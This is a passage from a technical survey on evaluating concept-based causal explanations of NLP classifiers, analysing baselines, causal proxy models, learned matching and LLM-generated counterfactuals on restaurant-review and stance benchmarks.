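Mistakes in the labels seem to matter little. Abraham and colleagues matched reviews on predicted labels, whereas Wu and colleagues describe matching on the labels of the true counterfactual. The scores of these two versions of the sampling baseline differ by no more than 0.01 for every model and distance.

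Running the original model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score. TCAV and ConceptSHAP both work on the original network, and they had the worst cosine errors for BERT. S-Learner replaces the network with a logistic regression on four labels and did about as well as sampling. Another of Wu and colleagues' baselines does not use the explained model. It averages the change in human star ratings over the training pairs, and its errors are within 0.02 of those of the explainer that averages the changes in the model's output. This works because models trained on star ratings respond to the concepts roughly as people do. For BERT, an explainer can therefore match CONEXP without any information about the model.

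The limits of erasure are harder to check. Erasure can represent only changes to "unknown", which make up about 30% of the total because the benchmark scores each change in both directions. This mismatch affects INLP and CausaLM equally, so it can't explain why their cosine errors for BERT differ (0.59 for INLP and 0.78 for CausaLM). The published scores average over all changes. Scoring the two methods only on changes to "unknown" would show how well they do the task they were designed for.

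INLP's performance is the hardest to explain with any of these accounts, because INLP has neither the direction nor the labels but ties with sampling on cosine for BERT. Abraham and colleagues suggest that a close connection to the original model may underlie success on the benchmark, since INLP and sampling both use that model while CausaLM trains a new one. A control experiment suggests a less favourable explanation.

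### The random-text control

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues tested a version of the baseline that ignores both the concepts and the input when it picks a text. If $r$ is a randomly chosen training text, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Random}_f(x,\, c \to c') = f(r) - f(x).$$

The table compares it with ordinary sampling, which matches the labels, on the five-way task. The better score in each pair is in bold.

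| | L2, matched | L2, random | Cosine, matched | Cosine, random | NormDiff, matched | NormDiff, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | **0.81** | 0.84 | 0.60 | **0.53** | **0.44** | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa | **0.83** | 0.87 | 0.61 | **0.53** | **0.46** | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 | **0.72** | 0.76 | 0.59 | **0.56** | **0.40** | 0.47 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | **0.85** | 0.65 | **0.57** | **0.50** | 0.55 |

The random text has the lower cosine error for all four models. It also has a lower cosine error than every explainer in the original benchmark, including INLP. Wu and colleagues don't discuss the result.

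Sampling probably did well because its estimates subtract the model's real output, $f(x)$. When a model is confident in its prediction, an edit can hardly make it more confident, so most effects lower the probability of the class it currently predicts. Subtracting $f(x)$ gives every estimate the same tendency, whatever text the explainer picks. The random explainer of Abraham and colleagues lacks this advantage because it subtracts one random probability vector from another, and its cosine error is 1.00.

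A rough calculation gives about the right number. Suppose that $f(r)$, $f(\tilde{x})$ and $f(x)$ are independent and have the same mean and variance $s^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(r) - f(x)) \cdot (f(\tilde{x}) - f(x))\big] = s^2,$$

and each of the two differences has an expected squared length of $2s^2$. The cosine similarity is therefore around one half, and so is the cosine distance. The measured values are between 0.53 and 0.57.

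An estimate can get this much credit even when it is badly wrong. Suppose the model is certain that a review has two stars, and that the edit raises the rating to four. The true effect is $(0, -1, 0, +1, 0)$. If the random text gets one star, the estimate is $(+1, -1, 0, 0, 0)$, which implies that better service would lower the rating. The vectors' dot product is 1 and each has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the cosine distance is 0.5. The distance treats the five ratings as unrelated classes, so an explainer gets half the credit for predicting that the rating will change from two stars, even if it predicts the wrong direction.

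Matching the labels makes the cosine error worse, probably for the same reason that sampling has poor cosine scores on the binary task, where estimates of tiny effects easily get the wrong sign. In an invented example with three classes, the model gives (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) for the input and (0.03, 0.12, 0.85) for the edited review, so the true effect is (+0.01, +0.04, −0.05).

| | Output on the chosen text | Estimate | Cosine | L2 |
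|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched review | (0.01, 0.04, 0.95) | (−0.01, −0.04, +0.05) | 2.00 | 0.13 |
| Random review | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | (+0.68, +0.12, −0.80) | 0.25 | 1.01 |

The matched review gives an almost correct estimate but gets the worst possible cosine score, while the random review implies a huge drop in the rating and gets a good score. Labels indicate how large a change to expect, but cosine ignores size. This fits the NormDiff results, where matching clearly improves the score for every model.

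The control also casts doubt on averages of the three distances, which Toker and colleagues use in their later benchmark. For BERT, the random text averages 0.64, the same as S-Learner and only 0.02 worse than sampling.

The control may not have used single reviews. The ablation study by Wu and colleagues includes a network with random weights, which assigns almost every text to the same class. Subtracting $f(x)$ from its output gives errors of 0.81, 0.52 and 0.55 for BERT, and all 12 scores across the four models are within 0.03 of those for the random text. If the untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.2, an L2 error of 0.81 implies that BERT typically gives its top class a probability of around 0.9. Two such confident outputs are about 1.3 apart when their top classes differ, so single random reviews should have an average L2 error of about 1, not the published 0.84.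 Even the Random Match baseline of Gat and colleagues, which matches the new value of the concept, had an error of 0.96. The published scores would make more sense if the code had used a random probability vector instead of the output on a random review. Either way, the vector contains no information about the concept, so the problem with cosine remains.

The next table groups the cosine errors for BERT by whether a method subtracts the model's real output on the input and whether it uses the new concept value.

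| | Subtracts $f(x)$ | Uses the new value | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Yes | No | 0.52 |
| Random text | Yes | No | 0.53 |
| INLP | Yes | No | 0.59 |
| Sampling | Yes | Yes | 0.61 |
| S-Learner | No | Yes | 0.63 |
| CONEXP | No | Yes | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | Yes | No | 0.78 |
| TCAV | No | No | 1.00 |
| Two random vectors | No | No | 1.00 |
| ConceptSHAP | No | No | 1.11 |

INLP's good score may therefore have little to do with the concept. Erasing part of the representation will often make a confident prediction less confident, which lowers the probability of the current class even if the erased directions are unrelated to service. Erasing random directions instead would test this. CausaLM also subtracts $f(x)$, but its second model is trained to make confident predictions, so its output doesn't become less confident in the same way. S-Learner's 0.63 is better evidence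 of useful information than INLP's 0.59, because the subtraction doesn't improve S-Learner's score.

### Causal Proxy Models

None of the seven explainers learned from examples of how the model's output changes when a concept does. Wu and colleagues designed the Causal Proxy Model (CPM) to learn from such examples. A CPM is a second network that imitates the explained model. Given an ordinary review, it should produce the same output as the explained model. Given a review and a concept change, it should produce the output that the explained model would give for the counterfactual text.

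Training requires pairs of texts $(x, x^*)$, where $x^*$ stands in for the counterfactual of $x$. Wu and colleagues tried two sources:

- Sampled pairs come from the smaller training set of 1,755 texts. Each text forms pairs with others that have the same labels except for one concept, just as in the sampling baseline. This gives 74,574 pairs.
- Human-written pairs come from the full training set and consist of reviews and their edited versions. There are 19,684 of them.

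The proxy has the same architecture as the explained model and starts from a copy of its weights. The explained model itself stays fixed. Both variants of the method share a loss for ordinary inputs,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} = \mathrm{CE}_S\big(f(x),\, \hat{f}(x)\big),$$

where $\hat{f}$ is the proxy and $\mathrm{CE}_S$ is a smoothed cross-entropy, which measures how far the proxy's class probabilities are from the explained model's. The smoothing divides the raw class scores by 2 before it converts them to probabilities, so that the less likely classes count for more.

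The variants differ in how they tell the proxy about the concept change. The input-based variant adds a new token to the end of the review, with a separate token for each change, such as "set service to positive". These tokens have no meaning at first, and the proxy learns one for each from the pairs. If $t_{c'}$ is the token, the second loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} = \mathrm{CE}_S\big(f(x^*),\, \hat{f}(x;\, t_{c'})\big).$$

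For the toy review, the proxy's input is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" followed by the token for positive service. It learns to produce the explained model's output for a version of the review with a friendly waiter.

The hidden-state variant leaves the text alone and changes the proxy's internal representation. It reserves a slice of the representation for each concept. In the proxy for BERT, each slice has 192 numbers and sits in the tenth of 12 layers. To change a concept, the method uses an interchange intervention, which copies part of the network's state from one input to another:

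1. Pick a source text $s$, which can be any training review with the new value, such as "Lovely staff, but the soup was cold."
2. Run the proxy on the source text and record the service slice.
3. Run the proxy on the toy review and overwrite its service slice with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute the output.

If $H_C$ is the slice for concept $C$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}} = \mathrm{CE}_S\big(f(x^*),\, \hat{f}_{H_C \leftarrow H_C(s)}(x)\big).$$

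The source text may differ from the input in many other ways, such as the cold soup. The service slice is the proxy's only information about the change, so training pushes the proxy to store everything relevant about service there and to keep the soup out of it. An additional loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}$, trains a small classifier to predict each concept's label from its slice. The total losses are

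$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} + 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Both variants explain a new review by subtracting the explained model's real output $f(x)$ from the proxy's counterfactual output, so their cosine scores get the same benefit as the random text's.

### How much the proxies improve on earlier methods

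The table shows the errors for BERT on the five-way task. The first row gives the best earlier score on each distance. These scores come from three methods.

| | Training pairs | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier score | None | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | None | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| S-Learner | Sampled | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| CPM, input-based | Sampled | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
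| CPM, hidden-state | Sampled | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| S-Learner | Human-written | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| CPM, input-based | Human-written | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| CPM, hidden-state | Human-written | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The results for the other models are similar. With human-written pairs, the input-based variant lowers the best earlier L2 error from 0.78 to 0.46 for RoBERTa, from 0.60 to 0.41 for GPT-2 and from 0.73 to 0.52 for the LSTM. With sampled pairs, its errors are 0.66, 0.55 and 0.66. Wu and colleagues write that both variants beat the best earlier score in every setting by a large margin, but the hidden-state variant with sampled pairs only ties it on NormDiff for RoBERTa, at 0.45. The improvement on cosine also looks smaller when compared with the random text. For BERT, sampled pairs lower the error from 0.53 to about 0.46, and human-written pairs to about 0.35.

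S-Learner hardly gains from the same data. Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxies' advantage most likely comes from training on counterfactual outputs rather than from the extra texts. The comparison supports this conclusion less than it appears to, because S-Learner is a logistic regression on four labels, and a model this simple may have little left to learn from more data. It also treats the additional texts as separate examples and ignores the pairing.

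An ablation of the hidden-state variant is more informative. Removing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}$ while keeping the other two losses raises the L2 error for BERT from 0.45 to 0.79. Removing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}$ raises it only to 0.47. The counterfactual loss is essential to this design, although some failure is inevitable without it because nothing else trains the proxy to respond when a slice is replaced.

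Another ablation tests how much direction matters within a single method. Wu and colleagues used the trained proxy but drew the source text at random, without requiring it to have the new concept value. For BERT with sampled pairs, the L2 error rose from 0.60 to 0.74, NormDiff from 0.38 to 0.54, and the cosine error from 0.45 to 0.53, the same cosine error as for a random text. When they chose source texts by predicted instead of true labels, the L2 error was 0.61, which again suggests that label mistakes do little harm.

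### What the proxies learn from each kind of pair

The gain from sampled pairs is puzzling at first, because they contain the same information as the sampling baseline. The previous section's formulas suggest an explanation. In a sampled pair, $x^*$ depends on $x$ only through the labels. The proxy sees many such partners for each combination of labels, and the average loss is lowest when it outputs roughly their average. (Because of the smoothing, this isn't exactly the average of the model's normal probabilities.) Its estimate is then close to

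$$m(\ell') - f(x),$$

where $m(\ell')$ is the model's average output on reviews with the new labels. This is the estimate that sampling would give with unlimited draws.

Unlimited draws should halve the expected squared error, lowering sampling's L2 error from 0.81 to about 0.57. The proxies have errors of 0.63 and 0.60. By the same formulas, S-Learner's error should fall between the single-draw and unlimited-draw errors if the correlation between the residuals of a text and its counterfactual is below one half. Its error is 0.74, which is within that range.

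Most of the improvement from sampled pairs could therefore come from averaging away the peculiarities of individual reviews, which doesn't require a second network. The ten-draw version that Gat and colleagues tested lowered sampling's L2 error for BERT by 16%, to about 0.68. That reduction is more than half the improvement from the proxies. A fairer test of the proxies would compare them with the average output on all reviews that have the right labels.

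Human-written pairs provide information that averaging can't, because the edit keeps the rest of the review. The proxy can therefore learn how the explained model responds to this particular text when the waiter is friendly. The L2 error is 0.45, well below the 0.57 estimated for unlimited sampling. For the benchmark's reviews, sampling seems to lack examples that show what stays the same when a concept changes.

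Some of this advantage may come from learning the crowdworkers' habits. The same workers could contribute edits to both the training and the test data, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. If workers tend to write harsh complaints when they make the service worse, the predictions of a proxy trained on their edits will reflect that harshness. However, the other methods gain little from edited texts. Adding these texts to the pool lowers the sampling baseline's L2 error for BERT only from 0.81 to 0.79, and S-Learner improves by 0.01. A general tendency among workers to exaggerate should have helped these methods too, so it probably explains only a small part of the proxies' gain. Habits that depend on the wording of a review could still contribute more.

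Two choices in the experiments also favour the proxies slightly. Wu and colleagues ended training when the cosine error stopped improving on the development set, which contains human edits, so even the proxies trained on sampled pairs depended on some human-written counterfactuals. For the hidden-state variant, they chose the location and size of the slices in a study that reports test scores, and used the best settings for the main results. The second choice probably made little difference, because it doesn't affect the input-based variant, which does about as well.

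Cosine was also a questionable criterion for stopping training, because a random text does well on it. In one run for BERT, the L2 and NormDiff errors were still falling when cosine had reached its minimum. Longer training might therefore have improved the proxies' estimates of how large the effects are.

### One explainer per model

A CPM takes much more computation than sampling, which needs no training apart from the concept classifiers. The proxy is as large as the explained model and trains for up to 30 passes through the data. One proxy covers all four concepts, whereas CausaLM needs a new language model for each. But every explained model needs its own proxy, and so would each updated version. The four models in the benchmark are small, so training their proxies took only modest computation. A large language model would require much more, and copying the weights is impossible if the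 model is only available through an online service.

The pairs also cost money. At the benchmark's rate of $0.25 per edit, the roughly 10,000 edited texts in the training set would cost about $2,500, before paying anyone to check the labels. A new concept would require new pairs. Sampled pairs are cheaper if the dataset already has concept labels, but in that case averaging may provide most of the benefit.

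A CPM is also a neural network whose workings are opaque. The sampling baseline runs the explained model on a real text, so a user can read that text and judge whether it is a fair comparison. A CPM returns only a prediction of what the explained model would do, so if it is wrong about an unusual review, a user can't tell from its output.

The hidden-state variant offers some insight because each concept has its own slice, but the separation is imperfect. Wu and colleagues traced which words influence the output through each slice. For a review that mentions loud music, friendly waiters and delicious pasta, the noise slice mainly responded to "loud" and the service slice to "friendly" and "waiter", but the service slice also responded to "delicious". In another test, they replaced the food slice with one from a review that doesn't mention food. This weakened the correlation between food and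 the predicted rating by 57.5%, but it also changed the correlations for other concepts.

Wu and colleagues propose replacing the original model with the proxy, so that one network both makes the predictions and explains them. For BERT with human-written pairs, the two proxies are about as accurate as the original, with macro-F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.69 compared with BERT's 0.70. They also predict their own behaviour somewhat better than BERT's. The hidden-state variant's L2 error is 0.38 when it explains itself and 0.45 when it explains BERT. But replacing the model can reduce accuracy. For the LSTM, the input-based proxy lowers macro-F1 from 0.60 to 0.54. Replacement also doesn't help an auditor who has to explain decisions that the original model has already made.

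## Better matching and counterfactuals written by language models

A causal proxy model explains only the network it was trained to imitate, but a good counterfactual text can be used with any classifier. Researchers have tried to get better texts by having a language model write them and by choosing more carefully among real reviews.

Wu and colleagues tried the first approach in 2022, as a comparison for their proxies. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with example pairs from the training data to change one concept in a new review. The generated review replaces the sampling baseline's random draw.

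With human-written pairs as examples, GPT-3 had L2 errors of 0.48 for RoBERTa, 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM. The input-based proxy had errors of 0.46, 0.41 and 0.52, so GPT-3 did about as well without any training. With sampled pairs, which consist of two unrelated reviews, GPT-3's error for the LSTM rose to 0.76, slightly worse than S-Learner's 0.73. GPT-3 probably imitated the examples, editing the review when given human-written pairs and replacing it with another one when given sampled pairs.

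In the main study of both approaches, Gat and colleagues (2023) tested all 24 concept changes on the restaurant benchmark, six for each of the four concepts. They explained five models. DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa had been trained for the five-star task on the original reviews, while two Llama-2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, rated the reviews without further training. The Llama models' output vector consists of the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" after a prompt that asks for a rating.

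### Asking a language model for the edit

The causal graph determines the prompt. It tells the language model which concept to change and which confounders to keep fixed, and it can add that mediators may change as a result. In the restaurant graph, the other three concepts stay fixed. Gat and colleagues compared three versions:

- In the zero-shot version, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) receives only the instruction.
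- In the few-shot version, the prompt also contains three human edits of the same concept, so the four concepts require twelve edits in total.
- In the fine-tuned version, a much smaller model, T5, learns from the benchmark's human-written training pairs.

### Learning which review to choose

Matching keeps to real texts but replaces the random draw with a search for the most similar one. An encoder $\psi$ turns each text into a vector, and the method picks the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity $s$ to that of the input:

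$$m(x) = \underset{x' \in D_{c'}}{\arg\max}\; s\big(\psi(x), \psi(x')\big).$$

$D_{c'}$ is the set of candidate reviews with the new concept value. The result depends on which texts the encoder considers similar. An ordinary encoder might put two reviews of lobster close together even if one diner loved the decor and the other hated it. Gat and colleagues therefore trained an encoder for each concept, using four sets of texts for every training review. For the toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter," with service changing to positive, their examples are:

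| Set | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | ChatGPT changes the right concept | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." |
| Matches | Real reviews with the desired labels | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." |
| Wrong edits | ChatGPT changes a different concept | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." |
| Mismatches | Real reviews that differ on other labels | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." |

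Training uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the input towards a positive set $X_+$ and pushes it away from a negative set $X_-$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, X_+, X_-) = -\log \frac{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(\psi(x), \psi(x_+))/\tau}}{\sum_{x_+} e^{s(\psi(x), \psi(x_+))/\tau} + \sum_{x_-} e^{s(\psi(x), \psi(x_-))/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, which makes small differences in similarity matter. With one text in each set, a positive similarity of 0.8 and a negative similarity of 0.6 give a loss of 0.13. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 2.13.

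The total loss has six terms, one for each pair of sets, and trains the encoder to rank counterfactuals first, then matches, then wrong edits, then mismatches. Wrong edits rank above mismatches because they keep the input's style and syntax. Training doesn't use the explained model, so the same encoder works for all five models.

### Errors with one text and with ten

Both approaches can also average the estimates from the ten nearest reviews, ten random draws or ten generated edits. The table gives the mean error over the five models and three distances.

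| | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned generation (T5) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Few-shot generation (ChatGPT) | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Zero-shot generation (ChatGPT) | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Sampling with all four labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an untuned sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching with an encoder trained on star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random matching on the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
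| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Generated edits have by far the lowest errors. For BERT, the zero-shot version has an L2 error of 0.47 with a single edit, close to the 0.45 of the causal proxy models trained on human-written pairs. The zero-shot version doesn't need any pairs or a separate network for each model it explains.

The small T5 model beats ChatGPT, probably because it learned from edits by the same pool of crowdworkers who wrote the reference texts. As with the causal proxy models, part of its lead may come from imitating the crowdworkers' habits. ChatGPT prompted without examples is not directly exposed to those habits, so its low error is better evidence for the approach than T5's. Its edits can still resemble those of human editors, for example by changing as few words as possible.

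Among the matching methods, the number of texts matters about as much as how they are chosen. Sampling with ten texts (0.49) beats learned matching with one (0.52), and random matching with ten (0.54) beats sampling with one (0.58). When both use ten texts, learned matching's lead over sampling shrinks from 0.06 to 0.03. Comparing a new method with a single random draw therefore overstates its advantage. Averaging over more texts takes little extra computation, because the explained model's outputs on the candidate reviews can be computed once and reused.

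Two of the weaker methods are propensity matching and matching with an encoder trained on star ratings. The encoder tends to put reviews with the same rating close together, so the nearest review with good service may have the same low rating as the input, which hides the effect of the service. This would explain encoder matching's cosine error of 0.79 for BERT, compared with 0.58 for sampling. Propensity matching pairs texts by the estimated probability that they have the new concept value. It is common in medicine, where patients with the same characteristics may or may not receive a drug. But a complaint about the waiter already shows the review's concept value, so the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and don't help much in choosing a match.

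In the earlier control experiment, a random text had a better cosine score than a label-matched one. Here the random text has the worse score for all five models, for example 0.62 against 0.58 for BERT. The two tests aren't identical, because random matching requires the new concept value, which the control ignored. The conflicting results still add to the suspicion that the control didn't use single real reviews.

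### Why averaging helps less than predicted

By the earlier formulas, averaging $K$ unbiased draws should multiply the expected squared error by $(1 + 1/K)/2$. For ten draws the factor is 0.55, so the typical error should fall to 74% of its original value. The measured L2 errors of the sampling baseline fall less:

| Explained model | One draw | Ten draws | Ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
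| DistilBERT | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| RoBERTa | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Prediction | | | 0.74 | 0.55 |

If we treat these as typical errors, averaging can remove only 33% to 37% of the squared error, instead of half. One possible reason is bias, which averaging doesn't remove. This bias could come, for example, from harsh edits by crowdworkers or mistakes by the concept classifiers.

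A shortage of candidates could also contribute to the shortfall. The pool contains about 730 reviews, an average of nine for each of the 81 label combinations, so many inputs probably have fewer than ten suitable reviews. But random matching has far more candidates and its squared ratios are still 0.63 to 0.66, so the shortage can't explain most of the shortfall.

The third possibility is that the metric understates the gain, because the prediction is about squared distances but the benchmark averages unsquared ones. In the earlier example, the model always outputs 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 for 90% of the reviews with the new labels. A single draw then has an average distance of 0.18. With unlimited draws, the estimated output is 0.9, which is off by 0.1 in 90% of cases and by 0.9 in the rest, so the average distance is still 0.18, even though the expected squared error has halved from 0.18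 to 0.09. With three equally likely ratings and a fully confident model, unlimited draws lower the average L2 distance by 13%, from 0.94 to 0.82, while the square-root rule predicts a 29% reduction.

The shortfall could therefore arise without any bias, because the explained models are confident. Publishing mean squared errors alongside the plain ones would show how much of the shortfall comes from bias. Either way, the earlier estimate that unlimited sampling would reach an L2 error of 0.57 for BERT looks too optimistic. Extrapolating from the measured values gives about 0.66, slightly worse than the 0.63 and 0.60 of the proxies trained on sampled pairs. The proxies may learn a little more from those pairs than a simple average does, although the two studies used different pools.

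Some of the improvement on cosine, in contrast, requires no information about the concept. Extending the rough calculation for the random text to an average of $K$ texts gives a cosine similarity of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(1 + 1/K)}},$$

so the cosine distance falls from 0.50 with one text to 0.33 with ten. Averaging makes the estimate less dependent on the peculiarities of the drawn texts, and what remains is mainly the subtraction of $f(x)$.

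Averaging improves the mean of the three distances for every method Gat and colleagues tested, as they report, but not always each distance separately. For learned matching, it raises NormDiff from 0.39 to 0.41 for BERT and from 0.37 to 0.38 for RoBERTa. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector, which can make large effects look too small.

When matches are ranked by similarity, using more of them also helps only up to a point. For DistilBERT, the L2 error of learned matching was lowest at around 20 texts and returned to the level of a single match after about 100. Later matches are less similar to the input, so adding them eventually increases the error. The best number presumably depends on the size of the pool, and Gat and colleagues suggest choosing it separately for each input.

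### What the encoder learns from generated texts

ChatGPT's edits keep the style and length of the diner's review, which the concept labels don't capture. Gat and colleagues argue that matching on these features makes estimates more precise, even where it isn't needed to remove bias. To test the parts of their method, they trained encoders without some of the four sets. They also tested each encoder on two enlarged pools, one made by adding the human-written reference texts and the other by adding wrong edits. The table shows the L2 errors, averaged over the five explained models.

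| Training | Original pool | With reference texts | With wrong edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Concept labels predicted by ChatGPT | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Faulty counterfactuals not filtered out | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| No counterfactuals | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| No wrong edits | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| No matches | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| No generated texts at all | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
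| No real matches or mismatches | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

On the original pool, the only realistic one, the choice of training texts hardly matters. An encoder trained without generated texts has an error of 0.66, compared with 0.65 for the full method and about 0.76 for the untuned sentence encoder. Training on real reviews sorted by their labels therefore gives almost all of the improvement. Training only on generated texts works equally well, so either source seems able to replace the other.

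The method had the same error with labels from ChatGPT as with human labels, so it can also be used on a dataset without concept annotations.

The sets matter more in the enlarged pools. Without wrong edits in training, the encoder is very good at finding a reference text, with an error of 0.06, but it also ranks wrong edits above valid matches. It has apparently learned to find the same review with a few words changed, regardless of which words. The full method is a compromise that does reasonably well in both pools.

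The matching encoder's low error in the pool with reference texts is easy to misread because the benchmark scores an explainer against these same texts. An encoder that always found the right one would have zero error. Gat and colleagues point out that learned matching outperforms even generation with this pool, but acknowledge that such a pool is impractical. The experiment shows that the encoder can recognise a human edit of the input. A fairer test of its potential would add edits by other workers, which would not be identical to the references.

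### A second benchmark, built with GPT-4

To check their results on another task, Gat and colleagues built a benchmark for stance detection, the task of predicting whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a subject. They started from 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The concepts are the tweet's subject and the writer's age, gender and job. Each of the writer's attributes has two possible values, such as teenager or elder for age and farmer or professor for job, plus "unknown".

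They left 30% of the tweets unchanged and had GPT-4 rewrite the rest to suit an assigned writer. They chose the assignments so that the concepts would correlate with the stance. GPT-4 then wrote the reference counterfactuals for the 500 test tweets. In one example, a tweet in the voice of a teenage girl begins "OMG, like," and the version in which she is a farmer begins "Gosh". The edit was meant to change only her job, but it also removed some of the language that marked her as a teenager.

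The benchmark explains two models, and the candidates for matching are always tweets about a different subject from the input. This is a hard test for sampling, because it can't match on the subject, which strongly affects the stance. In the original labels, 58% of the tweets about climate change support their subject, compared with about 17% of those about Clinton. Averaging the published errors over both models and all three distances gives:

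| | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generation (ChatGPT) | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Learned matching | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Matching with an untuned sentence encoder | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Sampling with labels | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Random matching | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The results follow the same pattern as for the restaurant reviews, and averaging is again important. Sampling with ten texts beats learned matching with one, and random matching with ten beats sampling with one. The paper's summary column lists an error of 0.66 for both sampling and random matching, but sampling's individual scores average 0.62.

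For one of the two models, all the matching methods probably have a higher L2 error than always answering "no effect". This model learned from new stance labels by GPT-4, which labelled 65% of the tweets neutral, so the writer's characteristics have little effect on its predictions. The matching methods have cosine errors between 0.84 and 0.89 with a single text. With errors this large, an estimate has a lower L2 error than "no effect" only if it is less than about a third as long as the true effect. The difference between the outputs on two unrelated tweets will often be longer than that.

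Generation's lead is harder to interpret here than on the restaurant reviews. ChatGPT wrote the explainer's edits, and GPT-4, a model from the same company, wrote the references. Their prompts were nearly identical apart from a request for the new stance label. Gat and colleagues mention that the references are model-generated, but the overlap is a serious limitation because any tendency the two models share will be scored as accuracy.

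### Speed and cost

The main argument for learned matching is speed. Gat and colleagues measured the time in seconds that each method needs to produce an estimate from a single text:

| | One input | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned matching | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Sampling | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| Fine-tuned generation (T5) | 0.84 | 84 |
| Zero-shot generation (ChatGPT) | 2.45 | 245 |

Sampling is slower than learned matching because it first has to run three concept classifiers on the input. The often-cited factor of 1,000 between matching and generation comes from the last column, where generation takes 100 times as long as it does for a single input. Matching processed the inputs as a batch, but the generated edits appear to have been timed one after another, so sending many requests at once would reduce the gap considerably. For a single input, ChatGPT takes about 80 times as long as learned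 matching.

Cost is now less of an obstacle to generating counterfactuals. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice each with *RATE*, a 2024 method, cost about $60, or around 0.12 cents per generated text. Crowdworkers received 25 cents for each restaurant review edit, roughly 200 times as much. Privacy can still rule out generation when the texts, such as medical records, may not be sent to an outside service. A model that runs locally, such as the fine-tuned T5, avoids that problem.

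### Generated counterfactuals since 2023

Later work has mostly kept the generated edits and tried to correct their faults. *RATE* demonstrates one fault in an experiment where the true effect is close to zero, because the reward model's score for a film review should not depend on whether the review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos only to reviews that did start with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose. Comparing each original with its rewrite therefore suggested that starting with a vowel lowers the reward, and this false effect grew with the number of typos. The estimated effect was near zero when the rewrite was compared with a second rewrite that restored the vowel but not the typos.

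Averaging ten edits would not have solved this problem, because GPT-4o corrects typos in nearly every edit. The second rewrite helps with average effects, which are what *RATE* estimates. It is less clearly an improvement for a single review, because it replaces the model's output on the actual review with the output on a cleaned-up version.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) deals with random error instead. The models it explains answer multiple-choice questions, and their answers vary between runs, so a few runs give only a rough estimate of an edit's effect. The method fits one statistical model to all the questions in a dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size. If gender strongly affects the answers to many hiring questions, the estimate for another hiring question moves towards a strong effect. The direction can still differ, since swapping the candidates' genders may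 help candidate A in one question and candidate B in another. Pooling the questions reduces noise without more edits, but it can exaggerate the effect in a question where the concept doesn't matter.

Another approach is to reject bad edits. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026), a language model labels the concepts in each new text, and the method keeps the text only if the target concept has changed as intended and no more than one or two others have changed. Otherwise the model gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, up to five times. The same model writes the edits, checks them and is also the model being explained, so it may miss its own mistakes. The check also covers only the listed concepts, so it would miss other changes, such as corrected typos.

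*Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether a measured effect is due to the concept at all. Changing a patient's gender in a prompt also changes the wording, and language models can react to wording alone. The paper therefore compares the effect of the edit with the effect of harmless rephrasing, and attributes only the excess to gender. The restaurant benchmark has no such control, so some of the effects in its reference texts could come from rewording. An explainer that rewords reviews in the same way would get credit for reproducing those effects.

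*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations using edited prompts, so both the original and the counterfactual text are available. Each claim it tests is that a specific edit, such as renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change is at least 50 points and false if it is at most 15. Because the claim is about the edit itself rather than a concept such as "good service", running the model on both prompts measures the effect directly, but the result applies only to that particular wording.

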